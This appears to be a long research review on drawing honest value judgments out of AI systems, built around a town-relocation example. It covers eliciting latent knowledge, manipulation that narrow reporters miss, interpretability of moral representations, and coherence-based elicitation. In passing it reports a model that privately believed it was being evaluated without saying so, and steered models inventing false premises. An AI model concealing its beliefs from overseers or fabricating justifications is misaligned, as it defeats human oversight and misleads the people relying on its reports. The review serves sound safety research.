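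In this framework, a question is the name of a variable, and an answer is one of its possible values. The council can therefore ask whether the plan is good only if somebody adds a variable for that. Suppose an engineer adds one called *G*, which depends on flood risk, soil quality, cost and the number of families the move would split up. The engineer must also write the rule that determines *G* from those four things, and that rule is the value judgment. Then asking for the value of *G* is as factual as asking about the diamond. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true, but for *G*, "true" would mean true according to the engineer's rule.

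Their definition of honesty asks only for the agent's best guess, so it is also permissive when the agent is unsure. If the agent gives "good" and "not good" a probability of one half each, it can honestly say either. If it leans towards "good" by 51 to 49, the honest answer is "good", with no sign of doubt, although a council about to buy out a whole town would want to know how confident the agent is. Friedl and colleagues recognise that one could ask for the agent's confidence, but they choose the best guess because it is simpler and closer to how language models talk.

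The narrow formulation also covers only questions about the values of variables, not questions about causal structure. This makes it narrower than the original, in which Christiano and colleagues handle their hardest cases by asking why something looks the way it does.

### Strawberries, ships and bad air

Christiano and colleagues discuss several cases in which no answer is clearly correct. In each, they give up the original question and try to keep a clearer one about how the situation came about.

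The ship of Theseus is an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after people have replaced every plank. Their version involves a chair and an AI that describes the world only as constantly changing physical fields. A person asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes if nothing has happened to the chair, even though its own picture of the world contains no lasting objects. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, or replaced it one tiny piece at a time, the AI must not say that it looks the same because it has been sitting there. People might disagree about whether the chair replaced piece by piece is still "the same", but the AI need not settle what sameness is. Likewise, the council could learn whether the new high street looks familiar because the old shopkeepers moved there or because the contractor copied the shopfronts,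 but it would get no ruling on whether the town on the ridge is still the same town.

The second case is miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. In this example, the overseers believe in miasma, but the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people use the word to explain. If a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, they would like it to say there was no miasma. But they do not insist on either answer, because the human theory is too poor to support unambiguous statements. They regard what the AI ought to say as a question for philosophy, not machine learning.

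This concession is a bigger problem for values than for facts. Some of the concepts people use to judge plans may, like miasma, track something real in familiar cases but rest on a mistaken picture of it. The old resident's fear of abandoning the dead may rest on such a concept. A reporter could apply the concept quite well in an ordinary churchyard dispute, but would have nothing to guide it when a whole town leaves its churchyard behind.

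In the last case, somebody asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch. Christiano and colleagues suggest tracing the object's history, since they do not expect an answer to "is that really a strawberry?" when it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of another strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. For the artificial one, the chain stops at something like "the atoms randomly coalesced". Christiano and colleagues hope people could check human reflection in the same way, by following each step back to a point nobody doubts.

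Ancestry is good evidence about strawberries because strawberries come from other strawberries. It is weaker evidence about plans, since the relocation may be unlike anything the town has done before and still be good. A later proposal, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, has the same limitation when applied to values. It proposes using examples without tampering to find the normal reason why footage shows the diamond in place, then testing whether that reason still explains each new case. A council could use such a detector to learn that a plan is winning approval in an unusual way. The detector would flag a plan that deceives the residents, but it might also flag one that pleases them by being better than any earlier plan.

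### Two things the method does not cover

Even if narrow elicitation worked, people would still have to choose between actions. Christiano and colleagues describe asking the AI "How good are the consequences of action A?" as the natural approach, but say it is "way outside the scope" of the narrow version. Very long-term futures are even harder to judge, because that would take facts that narrow elicitation cannot explain to people and concepts that people do not yet have. Christiano and colleagues give the example of whether an alien form of life is morally valuable. They propose that people leave such questions to wiser successors they trust instead of asking the AI.

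The council mainly faces the first of these two obstacles. Flooding, schools and debt are familiar enough that the system could explain most of what the relocation would do over twenty years, but the council still wouldn't know whether those effects were good on balance. If a plan reached centuries ahead, the council might not even understand the description.

The other omission is subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues point out that people looking at themselves a day from now can see that they have eaten and have not been shot, but can't necessarily see that someone has cleverly talked them into a view they would not endorse. In the main example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, a viewer concludes that paperclips are wonderful and devotes time to making them. The viewer looks back over those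 years of thinking and finds nothing wrong.

Narrow elicitation misses this because it lets the reporter treat whatever people cannot model as noise. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", people expect no explanation beyond chance, so the reporter may call it chance even if tiny machines in Bob's brain produced the answer. If Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume he learned it, and the reporter must not repeat that explanation if a machine supplied the word. The effect of one advertisement on someone's values five years later is closer to the "7", because people have little explanation for it beyond chance.

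This gap does limited damage when the question is one of fact, because manipulating the diamond's owner does not move the diamond. But changing the residents can change their verdict on a plan. For example, a relocation planner could choose the order of buyouts and the opening date of the school so that residents gradually come to want the move. The planner could do this without anyone lying to them, and a narrow reporter would truthfully report that nobody had lied.

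Christiano and colleagues propose a way to handle manipulation without detecting it, which relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it. For example, a viewer could have seen any of many advertisements and had no strong preference among them beforehand. In almost all of those possible futures, the viewer thinks a world full of paperclips is a poor outcome. The one future in which the viewer concludes otherwise is then suspect, even if nobody can explain what went wrong in it.

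They raise an objection to their own proposal. Suppose that slightly altering the atmosphere slowly drives people mad, in ways too subtle to notice. Most possible atmospheres would then lead to madness, so the majority view across them would be the mad one. They respond by favouring conditions close to those people are adapted to. They also admit that the comparison requires the AI to say what would have happened under actions nobody took, which may be impossible to elicit. The relocation adds a further difficulty because every option would shape the residents' values, including twenty more years by the river.

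### Are clear cases enough?

Despite these omissions, Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They argue that securing a good future is much like protecting the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Checking that people are safe should not involve borderline cases either. They argue that if it is ambiguous whether humans are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the overseer does not need to resolve the ambiguity.

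In the discussion beneath ARC's announcement of the work, the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar separated two problems. A labeller may misjudge a situation because the evidence is misleading, as with the faked footage of the vault. Or the situation may be so strange that the labeller would not know how to judge it even if they could see all the evidence. Christiano, Cotra and Xu accepted the distinction and said they were working on the first problem. One reply gave the example of a robber who steals the diamond with technology that no human could understand. This is still a case of the first problem, because people understand what it means for the diamond to be gone.

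That reply deals with strange causes of familiar outcomes, but not with strange outcomes. For those, the argument has to treat ambiguity as a warning. This is convincing when the question is whether people are alive, but less convincing when it is whether they are happy. If half the town enjoys the ridge and the other half grieves for the river, it is ambiguous whether the town is happy, but nothing has necessarily gone wrong. Many ordinary towns are already like this. An overseer who rejected every plan with an ambiguous result would reject the relocation, the levee and staying put.

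The argument also depends on being able to wait. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this in their assumptions, which include that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, and that people accept a future in which AI mostly does the basics until humans work out what they want. For a town on a flood plain, waiting is one of the options, and it means another flood every few years. Narrow elicitation could still help the council reject plans that put houses on poisoned soil or leave families with nowhere to live, but the council would have to choose among the remaining plans without the system's help.

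## Do language models represent good and bad internally?

Only experiments can show whether a model computes anything that varies with how good an outcome is, and whether it uses the result. Most experiments so far use short sentences about everyday conduct, which are very different from a twenty-year plan to move a town, but they can still show whether the model represents anything for a reporter to translate.

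Experimenters usually begin by reading a language model's *hidden state*, a set of activations for every word or part of a word that each layer updates as the model processes text. They can record the hidden states for sentences about good and bad conduct, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. A simpler method subtracts the average state for the bad sentences from the average for the good ones. Both methods produce a *direction*, and experimenters use a new sentence's position along it to measure how good the model represents the conduct as being.

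A hidden state may carry information that the model never uses, so experimenters next interfere with the computation. They copy one component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another, remove the component, or push the hidden state along a direction (*steering*). If the model's answer changes, that part of the computation helps produce the answer.

### One set of heads for cruelty and bad manners

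Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) report the most thoroughly controlled experiment of this kind in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They give a model an unfinished sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and compare the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "justified", with those of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". They tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Seven are base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the other seven are the same models after training to follow instructions.

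They looked for *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse of two matched phrases, replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase, and recorded how much the answer changed. Using 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive control pairs, they picked the ten heads in each model that looked most specific to morality.

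A head that changes this answer could be responding to moral content, to judgments of conduct under any norm, or just to the word "morally". To tell these apart, Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs whose two versions differ by one to three words or word parts. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child at a playground. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), taste, or the use of evidence. Descriptive pairs involve no judgment of conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Every pair appears with and without the word "morally".

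Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing each pair's category, and 227 pairs met the standard for inclusion: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference was, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, and how they would interpret each outcome, before running any model on the new pairs.

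Comparing raw effects would have misled them, because almost every head had a larger effect on the original moral pairs than on the original controls. They therefore used each head's share of the total effect on a pair:

share of head *h* = |effect of *h*| / (sum of |effect| over all heads)

They then divided the ten heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs about other norms. If the heads were specific to morality, this ratio would be well above 1. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio across the 14 models was 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads' share was slightly smaller on moral pairs. Even without the word, the heads had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they don't only detect the word.

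Even "judging conduct by a norm" may describe the role of the ten heads too narrowly. They carried about a fifth more of the effect for norms than for descriptions of things. But Liga and colleagues also wrote 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a village raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads responded to these just as they did to the pairs about norms. They seem to be involved in evaluation in general, including whether something is good or bad for someone.

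The models also depend on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better version of a moral pair, and 28% for pairs about other norms. On 400 sentences from ETHICS, a public collection of everyday scenarios that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, disabling the same ten heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the two classes, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

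The result is weaker when the model has to choose between two options. Liga and colleagues labeled the two versions of a pair A and B and measured the preference from the probabilities of the two letters. Removing the heads still took away 24% of the preference on moral pairs, but in only six of the 14 models was the effect larger than that of removing any of the random sets of heads tested, and in two models the preference grew. A council that asks a model to choose between the ridge and the levee is asking for this kind of choice. The experiments also measure how models complete short phrases, and Liga and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned models without their chat format, so the results don't show that reasoned replies in conversation work the same way.

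### Moral subject matter is not a moral verdict

The models can tell what kind of standard a case involves. When Liga and colleagues had them complete "is a matter of" after each phrase, the most probable standard matched the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This knowledge has little effect on the verdict. When the researchers removed a direction associated with moral words from eight of the smaller models, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2 to 11% in seven of them, with smaller or no falls elsewhere. A classifier could identify the standard from the output of the ten important heads 83% of the time, but it did equally well on ten random heads, so information can be readable almost everywhere in a model while having little effect in most of those places.

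Two other studies examine moral categories in more detail, using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and in some versions liberty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they averaged the hidden states on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, including some that broke only social conventions. They then tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

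In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated the posts from the baseline of social norms, but the two groups often overlapped heavily. The standardised distance between them, which is zero when they coincide, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering, which pushes the hidden state along a direction, had more consistent effects. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, it changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire almost in proportion to the strength of the push. Later training strengthened the directions in some model families and weakened them in others, but did not create them.

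Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes on three base models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one moral foundation from matched neutral sentences. In the main model, the average cosine between two probes' directions (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was 0.26 for the moral probes and 0.013 for six comparable probes for concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment. So the directions for the moral foundations are distinct but have something in common. This might be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to have more of it than neutral ones, but Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would settle this. The raffle pairs are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

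Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 300 dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would prolong the agony. The two relevant foundations accounted for only about 12% of a typical dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension and not a resolved judgment. The experiment can't rule out a resolved judgment, because the probes were trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text. A direction found this way would indicate that the nurse faces a conflict between care and authority, however the model would judge the nurse's action. A similar probe might show the council that the relocation raises questions of fairness, which the council already knows.

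### Good, true and expensive

If a probe trained on facts also responded to value judgments, an overseer might not need a separate method for values. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) report something close to this in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the line along which its hidden states varied most. Position on this line correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice. They found a second line the same way, using judgments about whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. The alphabet statements' positions on the two lines correlated at 0.995.

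The common line may represent agreement, so the near-perfect match does not show that the model regards its value judgments as true. In both tasks the model had to endorse or reject a statement, and a model that knows the alphabet endorses the true ones. Lu and colleagues call the line the "valence-assent axis", and they found that in smaller models it followed the model's own answers better than the correct ones. An expressivist could accept all of this, since a person can endorse a recommendation as well as a fact. A truth probe could therefore give an overseer a confident reading on "the relocation is good" that reflects only what the model is inclined to agree with.

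Lu and colleagues then steered the model along the axis while it reasoned about factual questions. When they pushed it towards a wrong answer, it often invented a premise to support that answer. For example, to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it asserted that *i* comes before *h*. The effect appeared in all eight models they tested and did not weaken as the models got larger. A model's explanation for a verdict may therefore come from the same inclination as the verdict, which would make it poor evidence that the verdict is right.

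Moral approval can also affect a language model's judgments about things unrelated to morality. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used 68 sentences whose moral and grammatical quality varied independently. People's ratings of the two were nearly uncorrelated (0.05), but those of one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 for grammar. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

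In a second set of sentences, an object such as a watch or a clock appeared in the background of a good or bad deed, and the same model rated the object's price. Its price ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the deed. When Cho and colleagues reversed the model's morality direction, the correlation between its ratings and the real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, so moral content had been interfering with the price ratings. Grammar and price did not interfere with the moral ratings, which stayed close to human ones. Large closed models did not show this interference in their answers, although some smaller models from the same families did.

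This matters to the council even if it asks only about facts. If a system's approval of the relocation influenced its cost estimates, the council would get a biased answer to a question that has a definite answer. The bias would be hard to notice, because the plans a system approves of may well look cheap for good reasons.

### A verdict, or the way people talk?

Language models do have an evaluative signal, and it affects their answers. Yu and colleagues, Reblitz-Richardson, Cho and colleagues, and Liga and colleagues all found their patterns in base models, which have not been trained on human ratings. A base model learns to predict text, which requires knowing what people say about somebody who mocks a crying child, but not whether they are right. The signal may therefore represent what people call good or bad.

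Most of the test sentences can't show whether a signal tracks ordinary opinion, informed opinion or any independent moral fact, because all three agree that mocking the child is worse. Liga and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of the five annotators chose the intended better version. This is a sensible way to find the mechanism, but it excludes cases like the ridge, where the residents disagree and the four readings of "good" give different answers.

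Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested harder cases. They took 302 dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to rescue hostages, breaks a moral rule, and varied the details in three ways. One version spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaces strangers with the decision-maker's family or friends. The available actions and the basic outcome stay the same. They put each scenario to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options.

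Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Family ties shifted people's choices most (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and explicit benefits (8), whereas explicit benefits had the largest average effect on the models. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the added details as they did.

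Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because a verdict should change when a relevant fact does, and many people think it matters whether the hostage is your daughter. But if the hostages' suffering has already been considered, a description of their screams should not change the verdict much. On this evidence, a model's answer about the relocation could depend on whether the planner's summary opens with flooded cellars or with the churchyard. It is uncertain how much of the shift comes from moral content, since Sauter and Schirmer did not test whether morally irrelevant additions would also change the answers.

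They could also control the effect in one model with 8 billion parameters. Subtracting the average difference that a type of detail made to the hidden state removed the shift towards rule-breaking, and adding more of it enlarged the shift. An engineer can therefore decide how much a model's verdict responds to suffering or family ties. But somebody has to choose the setting, and the model's internals do not indicate which one is right.

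An overseer might try to resolve these ambiguities with a tool that describes the hidden state in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description, with a higher reward for a closer match. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but had not said so. However, the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that it has become more urgent to improve and evaluate methods that inspect activations directly, as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Even a perfect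 description might show only that the model associates the relocation with approval, and the council would still need to know whose approval it is and which description of the plan it applies to.

### Does a model have consistent preferences of its own?

The council might settle for learning which plan the model itself favours. That requires the model to have reasonably stable preferences, and the evidence is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The experimenters fitted one score per outcome to some of the choices and used the scores to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average, and at least 89% of the time for every model and topic. The models' stated preferences were therefore largely consistent. But the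 paper also reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour, so a ranking of stated choices may be a poor guide to what a model will work towards.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test. Suppose a model prefers relocation to the levee in 70% of trials, and the levee to staying put in 80%. If every option has a fixed score and the inconsistencies are only random noise, the model should prefer relocation to staying put at least 80% of the time. In general, whenever a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time,

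p(A over C) ≥ max[ p(A over B), p(B over C) ]

All the models in the study violated this rule on every dataset, including one of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. No single ranking with independent noise could explain the violations. According to the paper's title, several rankings predict the choices better than one.

These findings are compatible because the first experiment counts which option a model picks, and one ranking can predict that well even when the strengths of the preferences are inconsistent. The inconsistency probably matters least for lopsided comparisons, such as relocating to the ridge or to a landfill. It matters more when the options serve different values, because a model might judge the plans by safety in one comparison and by attachment to the old town in another. Reward models usually assume one score per option plus noise, so a reward model trained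 on such choices would produce a consistent ranking of the council's plans that the original model does not have.

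## Can moral judgments be drawn out without human labels?

To use a model's evaluative signal, an overseer has to connect it to the question at hand. The obvious way is to show the model examples that people have labelled. In the river town, the council would supply those labels, but it is unclear whether the council can judge a twenty-year plan. Unsupervised elicitation uses no human labels. Wen and colleagues' version, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of answers that fit together according to the model. Other researchers have since tried it on moral questions.

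### How the method chooses its labels

ICM starts with a list of claims to be labeled true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It gives each complete set of labels a score with two parts.

The first part is *mutual predictability*. The program hides one label, shows a base model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

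*P* = Σ log p(label *i* | claim *i*, all the other claims with their labels)

A set of labels scores well if one idea explains all of them, because the model can then guess each label from the rest. Unfortunately, labelling every claim "true" is also easy to predict. The second part therefore counts contradictions, using simple rules. For example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. The total score is

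*U* = *α* × *P* − (number of contradictions)

where *α* sets how much predictability counts. Wen and colleagues usually begin with 50.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, only four sets of labels remain. One set favours honesty and cheating, another favours lying and correct code, and the model predicts the labels in both poorly. The other two sets are mirror images of each other, so both are coherent. The set that favours honesty and correct code scores highest because it fits the model's understanding of "harmless". Contrast-consistent search has no such way to tell which end of its scale means "true".

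Requiring the two labels to differ creates the same problem with parity that contrast-consistent search has. If relocation and the levee are on a par, the rule excludes the correct answer before the search begins.

The number of possible label sets doubles with every claim, so the program can't try them all. Instead it builds up a set gradually:

1. It picks a few claims, typically eight, gives them random labels and removes any contradictions.
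2. It picks another claim, which may be one it has already labelled. Claims that bear logically on the existing labels get priority.
3. It gives that claim whichever label the model finds most likely in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, it tries each consistent way of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the best score.
5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely the bigger the fall and the later the stage of the search.

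The last step lets the search recover from a poor start. On one benchmark, accuracy dropped only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong. When the search ends, the experimenters can use the final labels as examples in a prompt or train the model on them.

### Good replies and poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Alpaca, a dataset in which people compared two replies to the same request. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on ICM's labels, and it agreed with the majority of four people on 68.0% of test pairs. The same model reached 65.5% after training on crowd workers' labels, with one worker per pair. Contrast-consistent search reached 53.0%, barely better than guessing. ICM needed its consistency rule on this dataset, because without it ICM's search nearly always gave every claim the same label.

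This is a good result for a concept as loose as "helpful and harmless", but the test answers are majority votes. The result shows that a base model can already predict fairly well which reply most people would prefer, and that a single worker's labels are a noisy way to train it. In the terms of the council's question, ICM recovered a present verdict.

In one factual task, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which one the man wrote. ICM got about 80% right and human annotators 60%. The experimenters could tell that ICM had done better than people because the bloggers had stated their gender. Alpaca has no such independent answer to check against, so if ICM disagreed with most people about which reply was better, the scoring would count that as a mistake, even if ICM was right.

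ICM also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues had it label 5,000 pairs of outputs, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, gave this assistant about the same score as an assistant trained using production-quality human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

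To find ICM's limits, the experimenters also built a task it was bound to fail. They pretended to have a private liking for poems about the sun and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the understanding of "better" available in the model had nothing to do with the sun.

A town's values are likely to include some local preferences that the model hasn't learned. It may have read a great deal about flood safety and school places but nothing about why residents want to see the river from the church steps. ICM's judgment of the plan would then be coherent but would ignore the view of the river. Wen and colleagues suggest that people still write the principles, use ICM to judge which outputs follow them, and check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

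### Where does the supervision come from?

Much of the benefit does not depend on ICM's search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. The examples seem to help the model recognize what kind of question it is being asked, even when the answers are wrong. A simple loop, in which the model labels some claims, uses its own labels as examples for the next batch and removes contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of that gap.

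They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished 256 examples. They could see the drop because they had the correct answers. Someone using ICM for its intended purpose would not have those answers and could not tell when to stop.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the joint probability a model assigns to them, and show that ICM maximises a close variant of this quantity. Searching for coherent answers therefore means searching for answers that are simple as measured by the pretrained model. This helps when the probabilities the model assigns are close to those of the process that generates the correct answers. The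 supervision comes from the model's pretraining text.

That text is a reasonable guide to what is true in arithmetic, but on moral questions it is mainly a guide to what people have written. If most writers in a region had ignored seasonal workers, the most coherent label set available could ignore them too, and nothing in ICM would favor a different one.

Qiu and colleagues compare the end point of such a search to *reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. Philosophers have long argued over whether beliefs can support one another in this way without circular reasoning. ICM raises the same worry, since every label depends on all the others. A person in reflective equilibrium can at least revise their views when they meet a new case, such as a worker from the camp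 who turns up at the public hearing, while ICM works only with the claims on its list and the model's existing predictions.

### A test made of settled questions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to morality using four open-weight base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first tested it on 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. The smallest Llama model had scored only slightly above chance when asked the same questions without examples. ICM also beat chat versions of the models and matched or exceeded models trained on human labels.

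They then sampled 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS, the dataset that Liga and colleagues used for their examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Accuracy gains differed between the parts. On commonsense morality, which includes items such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 67% to 96% in a Mistral model of similar size. On utilitarian comparisons, it rose only from 52% to 60% in the same Llama model and from 76% to 82% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

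The utilitarian items in ETHICS seem simpler than Alizadeh and colleagues suggest. They think the items were hard because they require weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced ETHICS, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues asked workers to write two scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. In one pair, somebody learns that they have cancer on their birthday or on their wedding day, and ranking the two doesn't require adding up anything across people. The differences are often slight, and the prompt that Alizadeh and colleagues used may have made the items harder, since it asked which statement was "more useful" and then offered a claim about which was "more pleasant". The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could weigh the interests of a whole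 town.

The high scores also need careful interpretation, because Hendrycks and colleagues designed ETHICS to contain only clear cases. Several workers relabelled each scenario, and the team discarded those with low agreement. They took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster behaved badly, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. All the writers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, although annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels. This was a sensible way to test whether a model knows basic moral norms, but it means that the 86% score on commonsense morality is for questions that hardly anyone disputes, which would have excluded the relocation plan.

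Hendrycks and colleagues separately collected about 1,000 disputed Reddit posts to test whether a model would be less certain about them than about the clear ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed post gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50%. Their three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. Those models are tiny by today's standards, and current ones may do much better, but Alizadeh and colleagues didn't repeat this part of the test with ICM.

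Results on a third benchmark are hard to interpret because some of its statements can be read as either moral or legal claims. The benchmark combines articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, and it measures how consistently a model affirms each right for each group. Base models failed on 12% of the statements, chat models on 10%, and ICM on 4%. But "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own" is true as a moral claim and doubtful as a description of the law they live under, so a model that rejected it might have been responding to the legal claim. Failures were much rarer when the statements said that people *should* have the right.

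### Naming the people whose verdict it is

Disputed questions are easier to score once someone specifies whose answer they want. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer how a particular group would answer opinion surveys. They named a country or an American political party, had ICM label survey questions as that group would answer them, and put the labeled questions into a prompt for answering new ones. They counted an answer as correct if it was the one the group's members had given most often.

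With ICM's labels as examples, a 70-billion-parameter model predicted the national answers 71.7% of the time and the party answers 81.9% of the time. With real survey answers as examples, it scored 71.2% and 81.0%, so ICM's labels worked as well as the real answers. Their coherence seems to be the reason, because performance fell by about eight points on both surveys when the experimenters used labels that were equally accurate but less coherent. If a group's view on one issue constrains its views on others, coherent examples make its other answers easier to predict.

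The method did not significantly improve results for Nigeria or Russia, and it worsened them for Brazil. It helped with Democrats and Republicans but not with independents, who may share less of a common outlook. Mahbub and colleagues suggest asking real people the questions for which the model's inferred labels are least predictable. This improved results more than asking the same number of arbitrary questions.

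The council could use a model this way to draft the likely views of farmers, shopkeepers and tenants, then spend its survey budget where the draft was least reliable. But the output would be a forecast of what each group says, and a group's most common view can be held by only a small share of its members. The council would still have to decide what to do when the farmers and the tenants disagree.

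### When something else is more prominent than the answer

ICM failed on the sun poems because the model lacked the concept. An unsupervised method can also miss a concept the model has because another is more prominent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed how easily this happens to contrast-consistent search. They proved that for *any* way of sorting questions into two groups, some probe achieves a perfect score. Let *h* be 1 for questions in the first group and 0 for the rest. If a probe gives the "yes" version of each question probability *h* and the "no" version 1 − *h*, the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero. Both terms of the formula are then zero, whatever distinguishes the groups.

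Their experiments showed that this is a practical problem. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probes were meant to sort into positive and negative. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and the probes often sorted by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from an expert called Alice. The probes then sorted the reviews by Alice's opinion.

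Wen and colleagues propose mutual predictability to solve this problem, because it requires a label set to reflect a single concept according to the model. But "what Alice thinks" is also a single concept, so labels that consistently follow it are easy to predict from one another.

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more natural distractions. They did not run ICM, which is slow, but they included easy-to-hard probes and a loop that takes less compute, in which a model learns from its own earlier labels. The salience experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model. When they added a line to the prompt that a professor favoured one randomly chosen solution of two to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation had a much smaller effect.

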